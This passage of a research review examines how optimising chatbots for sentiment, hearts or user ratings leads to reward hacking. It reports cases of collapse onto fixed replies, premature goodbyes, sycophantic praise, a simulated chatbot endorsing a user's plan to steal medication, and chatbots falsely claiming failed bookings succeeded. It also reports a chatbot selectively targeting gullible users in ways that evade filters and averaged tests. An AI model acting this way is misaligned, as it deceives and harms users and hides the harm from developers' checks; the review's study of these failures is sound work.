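A post hoc metric should be independent of the reward. The phrase counts were largely independent in 2019, because the sentiment rewards came from the users' messages and the counts from the chatbot's. The combined reward of 2020 included the sentiment of the chatbot's own words, and a sentiment classifier will probably give a high score to "i'm so excited". After that kind of training, a high cheerfulness count mostly confirms that the chatbot learned what it was rewarded for, which is useful to know but isn't independent evidence of a side effect.

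The reference model is the natural baseline for these counts, since a trained chatbot's politeness may come from the text it first imitated. In the 2020 study, the chatbot rewarded for its own sentiment sounded more positive than the reference model, so the training had changed its tone.

Longer replies have more chances to include a listed phrase. If two chatbots each have a 1% chance of starting a cheerful phrase at any given word, about 10% of ten-word replies will contain one, but about 63% of hundred-word replies will. Counting phrases per hundred words avoids this problem. In the MIT sample, the unpenalised chatbot scored zero even though it wrote the longer replies, so reply length doesn't explain its lower score.

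Topic can matter even more. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models praised users more than their contributions deserved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41.9% of its responses to moral reasoning and 0.3% of its responses to chemistry answers. If users asked a new version more moral questions, its overall rate of undeserved praise would rise even if it behaved the same as the old version on each topic. Adding "What do you think?" to the user's message also raised the rate for Qwen3 30B from 20.4% to 37.7%.

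The conversations should also be new, as the MIT group's test conversations were, because a chatbot may have learned replies that suit only the exchanges in its training data. A careful evaluation would use both live conversations and a fixed set of messages. In a live conversation, a user's friendly answer prompts the chatbot to be friendlier still, so two chatbots soon receive different messages. Sending every version the same messages, as Saleh and colleagues did when they counted swear words, removes that difference but doesn't show how a tone builds up over a conversation.

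### Politeness classifiers and model graders

A trained classifier can recognise polite or cheerful wording that a phrase list leaves out, such as "delighted". Niu and Bansal's classifier and human judges both rated their stock-sentence system the most polite, so the classifier detected politeness reasonably well, but it did not detect the system's poor quality. A developer who uses the same classifier as both reward and detector will miss the classifier's mistakes, because training favours the replies it overrates.

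A large language model can also grade the replies. It can read the whole conversation and, in principle, take account of whether a compliment is deserved. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared this approach with several others. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 according to whether the praise was excessive, and two schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years in the classroom, provided separate labels. The table shows how well each method reproduced the labels. Guessing would score 0.5, and a method that ranked every excessive reply above every acceptable one would score 1.

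| Method | Match with researchers' labels | Match with teachers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the researchers' labels | 0.613 | |
| GPT-5.4 as grader | 0.700 | 0.699 |
| Earlier measures of social sycophancy | 0.763 | 0.708 |
| Amount of praise | 0.851 | 0.758 |
| Praise beyond what was warranted | 0.919 | 0.843 |

The classifier did little better than guessing, perhaps because it was trained on fewer than a thousand labelled replies. The last two methods also used a language model, but for a narrower task. The model went through each reply sentence by sentence, marked any praise of the user or the user's effort or work, and rated the strength of that praise from 0 to 1. The sum of these ratings is the amount of praise.

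For the last method, the researchers then subtracted the amount of praise that the situation warranted:

warranted praise = α × σ(b + c × (quality of the contribution − quality expected from this user)),

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the researchers fitted α, b and c to some of their labels. Anything left over is excess. Suppose that α is 2, b is −2 and c is 4, and that a reply contains one unit of praise for a correct sum, which has a quality of 1. From a five-year-old with an expected quality of 0.1, the sum warrants about 1.66 units, so there is no excess. From an engineer with an expected quality of 0.95, it warrants only 0.28, so the excess is 0.72. The same words can be kind to one user and flattering to another, which no list of phrases can register.

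Part of the method's lead comes from the researchers fitting it to their own judgements. It scored lower against the teachers' labels but still came first. People also disagree about what counts as too much praise. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two teachers agreed with each other at 0.581 and with the researchers at 0.454 on average.

The study also found that most of the praise from current models is about the user's work, such as "it's a strong, nuanced answer". The MIT compliment list consists almost entirely of remarks about the person, such as "you are beautiful", so it would miss most of the models' praise.

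Language models used as graders can also favor flattery. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues wrote 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is just lazy. They produced two versions of each answer, keeping them as similar as possible except that one agreed with and flattered the user more. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A developer who used one of these models to compare an old and a new version of a chatbot could therefore mistake an increase in flattery for an improvement.

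A grader trained on the same preferences as the reward model may share its bias and miss the drift. Bharadwaj and colleagues, however, found that the four reward models they tested favoured sycophantic answers about as often as people did, so the reward models did not share the graders' bias on this feature. The study asked the graders which answer was better. A grader that prefers a flattering answer might still identify the flattery if asked about it directly, so the wording of its instructions may affect the result.

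### Tone and agreement at successive stages of training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) applied the same tests to successive versions of three small open models. Each began as a base model, trained only to predict text. Developers then trained it to imitate example answers to instructions, and then to favour the better of two answers. Two of the models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, also went through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

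One test measures social sycophancy as the average of four rates, based on GPT-4o's judgments of replies to requests for advice and other personal posts. Two of the rates measure how often the model validated the user's emotions. The others measure how often it avoided direct guidance or accepted a doubtful assumption, so the score only partly measures tone. A separate test measures how often the model gave up a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question for a wrong one after being given arguments against its answer. All figures are percentages.

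| Test | Model | Base | After imitation | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |
| Giving up correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

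Social sycophancy rose by 27 to 35 points between the base model and the end of imitation training, and both measures of emotional validation jumped at the imitation stage in every model. Preference training then changed the overall score by at most 4 points. This complicates using a reference model as the baseline, because the reference model is usually the one produced by imitation training. Comparing against it shows what later training added but not how much warmth was already there.

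None of the three models was trained on users' sentiment, so these results do not show that tone rewards are harmless. Much of the imitation data also came from larger models that had been through preference training, so the small models may have copied a manner that this training produced.

Between the base model and the end of imitation training, all three models became more socially sycophantic but less likely to abandon a correct answer. A developer who ran only one of the two tests would have missed one of these changes. SmolLM3 did not improve steadily. Its rate of abandoned answers fell to 24.5% after an intermediate stage, but imitation training raised it again to 53.4%.

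The result for correct answers also depends on how the researchers apply pressure. In the test that Yang and colleagues used, another model wrote increasingly elaborate objections, ending with citations. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 versions of models from five families multiple-choice questions and replied to their answers with only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers, and every later version abandoned correct answers more often than its base model. Giving way to a bare objection is clearer evidence of sycophancy, because a model that yields to a detailed rebuttal may be responding to its arguments.

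Yao and colleagues also showed that how often a model changes its answer depends on both how far the user's claim moves it and how sure it was beforehand. Suppose a model favours the right answer over a wrong one by 3 to 1, and a user's claim makes the wrong answer five times as likely relative to the right one. The odds become 5 to 3 for the wrong answer, and the model switches. If the claim has the same effect on a later version that starts at 20 to 1, that version still favours the right answer by 4 to 1 and doesn't switch. To separate the two factors, the researchers compared the model's answer probabilities with and without the claim, and compared claims only on questions where the model was about equally sure beforehand.

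## Wedding parties and fixed replies from over-optimised scores

The MIT group used a KL penalty to limit how far training changed its chatbots, and chose the best version of each by hand. When a policy is optimised much harder for a score, it often produces the same text, or the same kind of text, whatever the user says.

### The wedding parties

The best-known example is an anecdote about OpenAI researchers, who are said to have accidentally over-optimised a GPT model using a reward from a second model that scored text for positive sentiment. Afterwards, its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever opening they gave it. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model broke off and started a new section with an unrelated story about a wedding. The anecdote comes from forum posts about AI safety, and no paper documents the model or its training. A comment on *RLHF does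 not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* attributes the anecdote to Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI at the time.

The forum discussion's explanation is that the sentiment model was a weak predictor, probably more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding was the highest-scoring ending for any story. This fits Korbak and colleagues' result that, without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. It also explains why the opening stopped mattering, since a wedding sounds happy after almost any opening. A reward for how well a reply answers a question would favour different replies to different questions.

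According to the same comment, researchers may miss this kind of collapse if they use the common measure of how unpredictable a model's next word is. A story can reach a wedding by many routes, with each word about as unpredictable as in ordinary text. In the comment's analogy, a grandmaster playing a mediocre opponent may have many good moves that all lead to a win. To see the collapse, researchers have to compare whole stories written from different openings.

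OpenAI did publish a similar experiment. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained versions of GPT-2 to continue short excerpts from books in a positive way. In one version, the reward was the log odds that the text was positive, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability given by a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. Without a KL penalty, the policy wrote almost the same gibberish after every excerpt, including one about whether a man had really been on a plane that exploded. The gibberish began "! These These These sound flowed instantly". The average reward was about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that the text was positive. A bonus for less predictable output only made the gibberish more varied.

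The wedding stories were readable, so something probably kept that policy close to ordinary language, perhaps a penalty or just a shorter training run. The forum posts don't include this detail. An accident in the 2019 project shows that a policy can stay fluent and still collapse onto one subject. A coding error rewarded the model for negative sentiment, while the penalty still kept its language natural. Human labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

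A KL penalty can allow this because changing the subject adds little KL divergence. Suppose the reference model turns one story in 1,000 into a wedding party. A policy that wrote only those stories, in the same relative proportions, would have a KL divergence from the reference model of log(1,000), or about 6.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural). In their main sentiment experiment, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted the penalty during training to keep the divergence at about 10 nats. At that divergence, a policy could write about only one subject if the reference model chooses it at least once in about 22,000 texts.

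### One reply for every conversation

Scores that take the conversation into account can fail in the same way. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (2022), Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues studied trained metrics, which are models that read a conversation and a reply and estimate how good the reply is. They used these metrics as rewards for Blenderbot, an openly available chatbot, without a KL penalty. The six scores were MAUDE, ATT, three from USR (two partial and one combined) and one from Blenderbot's own language model. The researchers trained with each score on three collections of conversations, repeated every run ten times and kept the highest-scoring result.

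In 13 of the 18 combinations, the chatbot settled on a fixed reply. In three it mostly repeated the conversation back to the user, and in two it filled in a template with words from the conversation. The table shows the fixed replies for MAUDE, whose highest possible score is 1.

| Conversations | Fixed reply | Its score | Blenderbot before training | Human replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday topics | "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" | 0.985 | 0.664 | 0.898 |
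| Emotional experiences | "I wish I could go back in time and be a kid again ..." | 0.976 | 0.820 | 0.942 |
| Getting acquainted | "What kind of work do you have? ..." | 0.933 | 0.844 | 0.951 |

The reply about the car scored 0.99 in a conversation about whether a Mr Zhang had heard from his boss.

MAUDE was a fairly poor metric even for ordinary replies, where its correlation with human ratings was between 0.09 and 0.36, depending on the collection. But one of USR's partial scores, which had correlations of 0.52 to 0.61, was just as easy to exploit. On everyday topics, copying the conversation back scored 0.998 on it, compared with 0.928 for human replies. A metric can therefore rank ordinary replies quite well and still fail once a policy trains against it.

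Some of the fixed replies were courteous. In conversations about emotional experiences, the chatbot trained on the reward from Blenderbot's language model most often replied, "I'm so sorry to hear that. What happened, if you don't mind me asking?" Seen once, after bad news, this would probably seem a good reply. But the same collection also includes good news. When a speaker said that a presentation had gone well, the chatbot trained on USR's combined score replied in part, "i'm sorry to hear that. what do you mean by that?" This reply scored 9.07 on the metric, above the average of 7.61 for human replies.

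Deriu and colleagues concluded that all the metrics failed to recognise degenerate replies that people identify easily, and they knew of no remedy. As a simple check, they measured the share of test conversations that received exactly the same reply. In one run that share rose from 0 to 94% while the average reward rose from 0.78 to 0.92, so a designer who followed only the reward would have thought the system was improving.

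### Where quality peaks

These cases show the end result of over-optimisation but not when it begins. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the process from start to finish. Tracking quality during training would take a very large number of human judgements, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its choices between pairs of replies, then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies while recording both scores.

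They plotted the scores against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. The proxy score kept climbing, eventually in a nearly straight line, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (α − β × log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the score rises at first and β how soon it turns. The slope of this curve is α − β − β × log d, so the peak comes where log d = α/β − 1.

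As a hypothetical example, suppose α = 1, β = 0.4 and the proxy score equals d. The peak is then at log d = 1.5, or d ≈ 4.5.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |

At d = 8 the proxy score is four times as high as at d = 2, yet the replies are slightly worse. At d = 12.2 they are no better than before training. The gold score also changes little near its peak. It is still 1.70 at d = 6, so a designer who tested the chatbot shortly after the peak might not notice the decline.

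The researchers also tried best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n replies and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With this method, the gold score followed d × (α − β × d), which peaks at d = α / (2β). They chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions for n up to 60,000.

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall by itself. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but would never drop. If the noise varied as much as the gold score, the gold score would rise half as fast as the proxy. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to replies unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in that data, a proxy may keep rewarding length even when answers are far too long. The same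 could happen with warmth, which may go with good replies up to a point.

Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. A KL penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve but did not raise the gold score at a given distance, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings. A more basic limit is that the gold score also came from a reward model. If that model overrated flattery, more flattery would raise the gold score, and the curve would not show a problem.

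Those experiments date from the GPT-3 period, but newer work supports the first half of the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, compared with 6 billion in 2022, and derived a limit on how much quality can rise. If the quality of the reference model's replies follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, shifting the whole distribution up by g produces a KL divergence of g² / (2σ²) nats. A divergence of K nats therefore corresponds to an improvement of σ × √(2K). This explains why the gold score first rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

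They added a second limit, based on the data. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M different replies and, in their model, gives no information about any others. The best of m random draws from a normal distribution is at most about σ × √(2 log m) above the average, so the possible improvement grows only with the square root of log M. The 2022 study had found no clean rule for the amount of data. If the new rule holds exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%.

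Aouad and colleagues tested this range with three sizes of proxy. For the smallest, the predicted rule fit barely better than a plain logarithm, explaining 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores against 99.0%. The predicted rule did significantly better for the larger proxies when the labels were free of noise. In every case tested, more data brought much less than proportional gains. A model again supplied the preferences, and the researchers selected or reweighted sampled replies without training a policy. Their theory predicts the peak score but gives no formula for the decline after it, so the evidence for the decline's exact shape still comes from the 2022 curves.

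### Errors with heavy tails

The square-root rule depends on extreme scores being very rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied cases where they are less rare, splitting the proxy reward into a reply's true value and an error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. They showed that if the error has a heavy tail across the reference model's replies and the true value does not, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. On average, the replies from these policies are hardly any better than the reference model's.

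Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time but occasionally gives a reply whose score is far too high. It can raise the average reward by about one point by giving replies that score above 10 in 10% of cases, above 100 in 1%, or above 10,000 in 0.01%. The KL divergence depends on how rare such replies were before training. The table compares a heavy tail, in which the probability of exceeding x is 1/x², with a standard normal distribution.

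| Score exceeded | Share of replies | Cost with heavy tail (nats) | Cost with normal tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.14 | 5 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.04 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0008 | 5,000 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed to gain a point shrinks as the errors become more extreme, so even a strict penalty does little to restrain the policy. It grows with the normal tail, where the smallest divergence that gains a point is half a nat, achieved by shifting the whole distribution slightly. Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty works under better conditions. If errors and true value are independent and both have light tails, and true value has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty raises the average true value without limit.

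The theorem proves that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. The researchers examined two open reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one, Starling 7B, overrated. Using the best of these in 1% of replies would use about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. However, they could search only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and doubted that errors are independent of quality in practice.

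A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tail problem, and many tone scores are bounded. Neither a politeness probability nor MAUDE's score can exceed 1, yet Blenderbot still collapsed into asking a single question about a car. So a heavy tail isn't needed to explain the fixed replies. A heavy-tail failure would also look different, because nearly all of the chatbot's conversations would seem normal.

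### The same reward under mild pressure

Policies trained on the Amazon-review classifier's scores produced gibberish without a KL penalty, and readable, often courteous prose with one. In one excerpt used as a prompt, a woman looks up at a man called Gunnar and gets to her feet as calmly as she can. The original model continued with lines such as "I will not fight", while one continuation from the classifier-trained policy began "I am very pleased to meet you".

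Ziegler and colleagues also had labellers pick the most "positive and happy" of four continuations, and trained a policy on about 5,000 such choices. Labellers preferred this policy's writing to the original model's for 88% of excerpts and to the classifier-trained policy's for 77%. They were again judging happiness, so these results are weak evidence about whether the stories were better.

The paper prints nine random continuations from each model, three for each of three excerpts. Someone smiles in six of the nine continuations from the policy trained on human choices, two from the classifier-trained policy and none from the original model. The sample is small, but the difference is large. In one excerpt, three people who hope to help some villagers walk up to the counter of a police station, and the policy trained on human choices has the officer smile in all three continuations. One such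 smile is believable, and a reader who saw only one continuation would take it for good manners.

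## Chatbots trained on reactions from their users

In those experiments, models or paid labellers scored the text. A chatbot company can instead record how users respond to each reply. One study of such records provides the strongest evidence that rewarding positive sentiment can improve a chatbot. Other work found that rewarding users' reactions can also teach a chatbot to end conversations too early and, in experiments with simulated users, to encourage addictions.

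### Choosing replies that draw a happy answer

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2024) used conversations between the public and a later version of Blenderbot, which Meta had put online. The data, collected from August 2022 to January 2023, contained 3.1 million messages from the chatbot and as many from users. The researchers labelled each of the chatbot's messages good or bad according to what the user did next. They tried labelling by whether the user answered, whether the answer was long (at least 5 or at least 20 words), and whether an answer of at least five words sounded positive, joyful or at least not negative. They also tried the length of the rest of the conversation, but their classifiers predicted it with less than 60% accuracy, where guessing would get 50%.

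For each remaining signal, a classifier learned to predict whether the user would react in the desired way, given the conversation and a proposed reply. These classifiers were right 60–76% of the time. Blenderbot then generated 20 candidate replies, and the program kept the one with the highest score.

This method is best-of-n sampling, which Gao and colleagues also studied. With n = 20, it optimizes the score only mildly. The KL divergence from the original model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 2 nats for 20 replies, compared with about 10 in Ziegler and colleagues' main sentiment experiment.

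Five crowd workers voted on each pair of replies, comparing a chosen reply with an ordinary Blenderbot reply. In the table, "lead" is the percentage of comparisons the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost. GPT-3.5 labelled 200 replies per signal for the other qualities, and its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time.

| Signal used to choose the reply | Lead (points) | Controversial | Unfriendly | Off-topic |
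|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary replies) | | 17.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| User answers at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| Answer of 5 words or more | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 13.0% |
| Answer of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| Answer not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 14.5% |
| Positive answer | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 11.0% |
| Joyful answer | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 12.0% |

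Replies chosen only to get an answer from the user were more controversial than ordinary ones and no better overall. Pang and colleagues suggested that these replies may have provoked people into writing back. Replies chosen to get long answers won the most comparisons, but they were unfriendly slightly more often than ordinary ones. Long answers may also come from angry users.

Selecting for joyful answers improved the replies without this side effect. Controversial replies fell from 34 in 200 to 17, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The drop in unfriendly replies, from 18 to 12, could easily be due to chance. Only the leads for joyful answers and for answers of 20 words or more were significant at the 5% level, so the evidence supports rewarding joy more than rewarding positive sentiment in general.

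The size of the benefit is also uncertain. As a check, the researchers had the program choose the candidate that Blenderbot considered most probable, with no information about users' reactions. Those replies beat ordinary ones by 3 points, and the replies chosen for joy beat the most probable ones by only 4 points. The researchers also told the crowd workers that a good reply is "sensible, engaging, and friendly", which favours any method that makes replies friendlier.

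The MIT chatbots rewarded for users' sentiment did not improve on their reference model. Pang and colleagues' results likely differed partly because they had about 70 times as many exchanges to learn from, and partly because they left the chatbot's own probabilities unchanged. Every candidate reply was therefore something Blenderbot would have written anyway in that conversation, and the policy could not narrow to a few phrases.

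The study did not test whether the chosen replies agreed with users' mistakes. Pang and colleagues warned that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as a user's anger about an injustice or account of a bad day.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta optimized much more strongly for a similar signal and tested the result on the public. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which the company calls a Love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues reported in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) that about one reply in a thousand gets one.

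They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them tended to keep using the chatbot. If the share of replies with a heart on someone's first day was 10 percentage points higher, their odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. These are correlations, and someone who already likes the chatbot will probably both give hearts and come back.

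The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, of which 100,000 had received a heart, to estimate the probability that a reply would get one. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with a heart higher about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot also had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested those versions on users.

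This reward model predicted hearts very well, but it was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style, so they combined it with two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, and used a KL penalty.

They trained three versions of Llama 3 70B, one of Meta's language models. All three used a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, but the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In the live test, each version answered at least a million messages.

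| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in the safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, an increase of 28% means about 280 more hearts per million replies, with a 95% confidence interval of 187 to 374. For the version with a weight of 0.1, the interval is 7 to 187, so that increase might be tiny. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats every message as independent although one person may send many.

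It is hard to judge from the raw scores how much helpfulness fell. If they are log odds, as is usual for a reward model trained on people's choices between two replies, the gap of 0.25 between the first and last versions means an annotator would prefer the first version's reply about 56% of the time.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks, though the length of the replies hardly changed. When a user expressed gratitude, the version without the heart reward wrote "No worries, take care!" and wished them a wonderful rest of the day. A version trained for hearts wished the user a day of "joy, love, and positivity" and added "Keep smiling!" Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

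The chatbots also began to say goodbye too soon. One answered a greeting with "Hello! It was nice chatting with you" and wished the user a wonderful day. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, the version with the highest weight repeatedly said "Bye!" and "Take care". Users often give a heart as they close a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The reward model had learned to associate goodbyes with hearts, but a goodbye in the middle of a conversation doesn't make it pleasant. The MIT chatbot that answered a greeting by wishing its user a great day may have picked up the habit the same way.

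Han and colleagues called the goodbyes reward hacking, but goodbyes can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. If replies containing "bye" kept earning hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase total hearts by about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone. Whether that part is also reward hacking depends on whether users were better off, which the live test did not measure.

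Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without the heart reward. When a user said their day was going badly, the original version ended by asking what was on their mind. The higher-scoring reply left out that question and introduced a list of places to get help, with a reminder that "tough times are temporary". This reply is polite and encouraging, but a user who wanted to talk might find it less kind.

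The version with a weight of 0.1 did not repeat its goodbyes, and Han and colleagues judged that it balanced hearts and helpfulness well. They found that trying several weights effectively limited over-optimisation, but said that preventing it completely was still an open problem.

### Users who are pleased too early

Hearts and friendly answers show how people feel when they read a reply, before they know how its advice will turn out. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated conversations in which that first reaction could be a poor guide to how the advice turned out. They studied what a chatbot would learn from its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later used ratings of this kind in the GPT-4o update it withdrew.

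The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In most of the experiments, the same model also played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training then made replies like those in the top group more likely and those in the bottom group less likely. The researchers repeated this cycle with new conversations until the ratings stopped rising.

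There were four settings:

| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit or plan | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Hearing no mention of an error | To claim that a failed booking had succeeded |
| Advice | A good experience after trying something risky | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme opinions |

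The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds, even though the original model almost never gave them except in some of the advice conversations. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy more cards. She wrote that she just needed someone to say it was okay. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and said it was proud of her. This reply combines flattery with sycophantic agreement and would probably score very well with a sentiment classifier.

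The booking setting shows most clearly why an immediate reaction is a poor measure of benefit. A user asks for theatre tickets, the booking system fails, and the chatbot says the tickets are booked. The user is pleased and gives a high rating, which stays unchanged when they find out at the theatre that they have no tickets. Feedback given after the performance would be very different.

The signals in the other two studies have the same weakness. Pang and colleagues took theirs from the user's next message. A heart can come a little later, but usually still before anyone has acted on the reply. A user who doesn't notice a factual error may give a heart to a false answer as readily as to a true one, which may be why Meta's reward model was so poor at recognising factual replies.

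Measuring how much people use a chatbot covers a longer period, but people may use it more because it helps them or because they have come to depend on it, and usage figures alone don't show which. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta improved chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 generations, guided partly by reward models that estimated users' engagement. In seven-day tests between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of eight new versions increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

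### Targeting the users who can be swayed

Most people would probably not thank a therapist for encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of simulated users. Some rewarded encouragement of their harmful habits, and the rest rewarded sound advice. Each conversation began with a short user profile, like one a chatbot's memory might contain. The profiles described users who could be swayed as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and made the others seem independent.

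Even when only 2% of users could be swayed, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The 2% was a setting of the experiment, not an estimate of how many real people are vulnerable in this way.

A simple calculation shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose that encouraging a harmful habit raises the rating by 3 points with a user who can be swayed and lowers it by 3 points with anyone else. If the chatbot had to treat all users alike, encouragement would change its average rating by 0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 3, or about −2.9 points, so training would discourage it. If the chatbot can tell the users apart, it can encourage only the 2% who can be swayed. Its average rating then rises by only 0.06 points, but training would still reinforce the behavior because the other users' ratings don't fall.

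The chatbot could also learn whom to target from cues unrelated to gullibility. In further experiments, half of the users could be swayed, and the researchers varied what the chatbot knew about them. In one version, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for those who could be swayed and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than with the original profiles. The researchers suspected that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful at first. In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the chatbot had to work out from the conversation which users could be swayed. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with those users and in 20% of conversations with the others.

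Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards, but neither reliably prevented this. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, only slightly reduced the harmful replies. Using GPT-4o mini to filter out harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. The filter often missed this subtler behaviour, even though its input included the failed booking and its instructions described hiding an error from the user as deceptive.

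Asking the model to reason before replying did not help either. Its reasoning almost never led it to avoid a harmful reply, and usually justified encouraging the habit as being for the user's own good. The researchers found the same kinds of behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so using a larger model did not avoid the problem.

Standard sycophancy tests also did not reliably reveal the harm. One test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer, and another checks whether it judges an argument or poem more kindly when the user claims to like it. Scores often changed little even when all the simulated users could be swayed, and did not change at all when only 2% could. Adding safety examples to the training made some scores better than before, but the chatbot still encouraged harmful habits. The tests cover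 different topics from the training conversations, and the people in them do not resemble the users the chatbot had learned to target. To detect the problem, a developer would have to test conversations like those used in training and score each type of user separately, because an average over all users would hide it.

### What simulated users can and cannot establish

The users in these experiments were simulated. A language model decided what would please each one, following the researchers' instructions, and the booking system failed every time. Williams and colleagues accepted that parts of the setup were unrealistic. They wanted to show that such behaviour can arise in plausible conditions, and did not try to estimate how often it would. They defended the simulation by arguing that the result requires only a few real users to reward harmful replies, which is more believable than most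 users doing so.

A chatbot can also learn to exploit the program that simulates the user, as Su and colleagues' chatbot did. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes this problem in systems that carry out tasks for a simulated user. When the simulator's replies were very predictable, training produced high scores but less robust behaviour. More varied replies reduced the problem.

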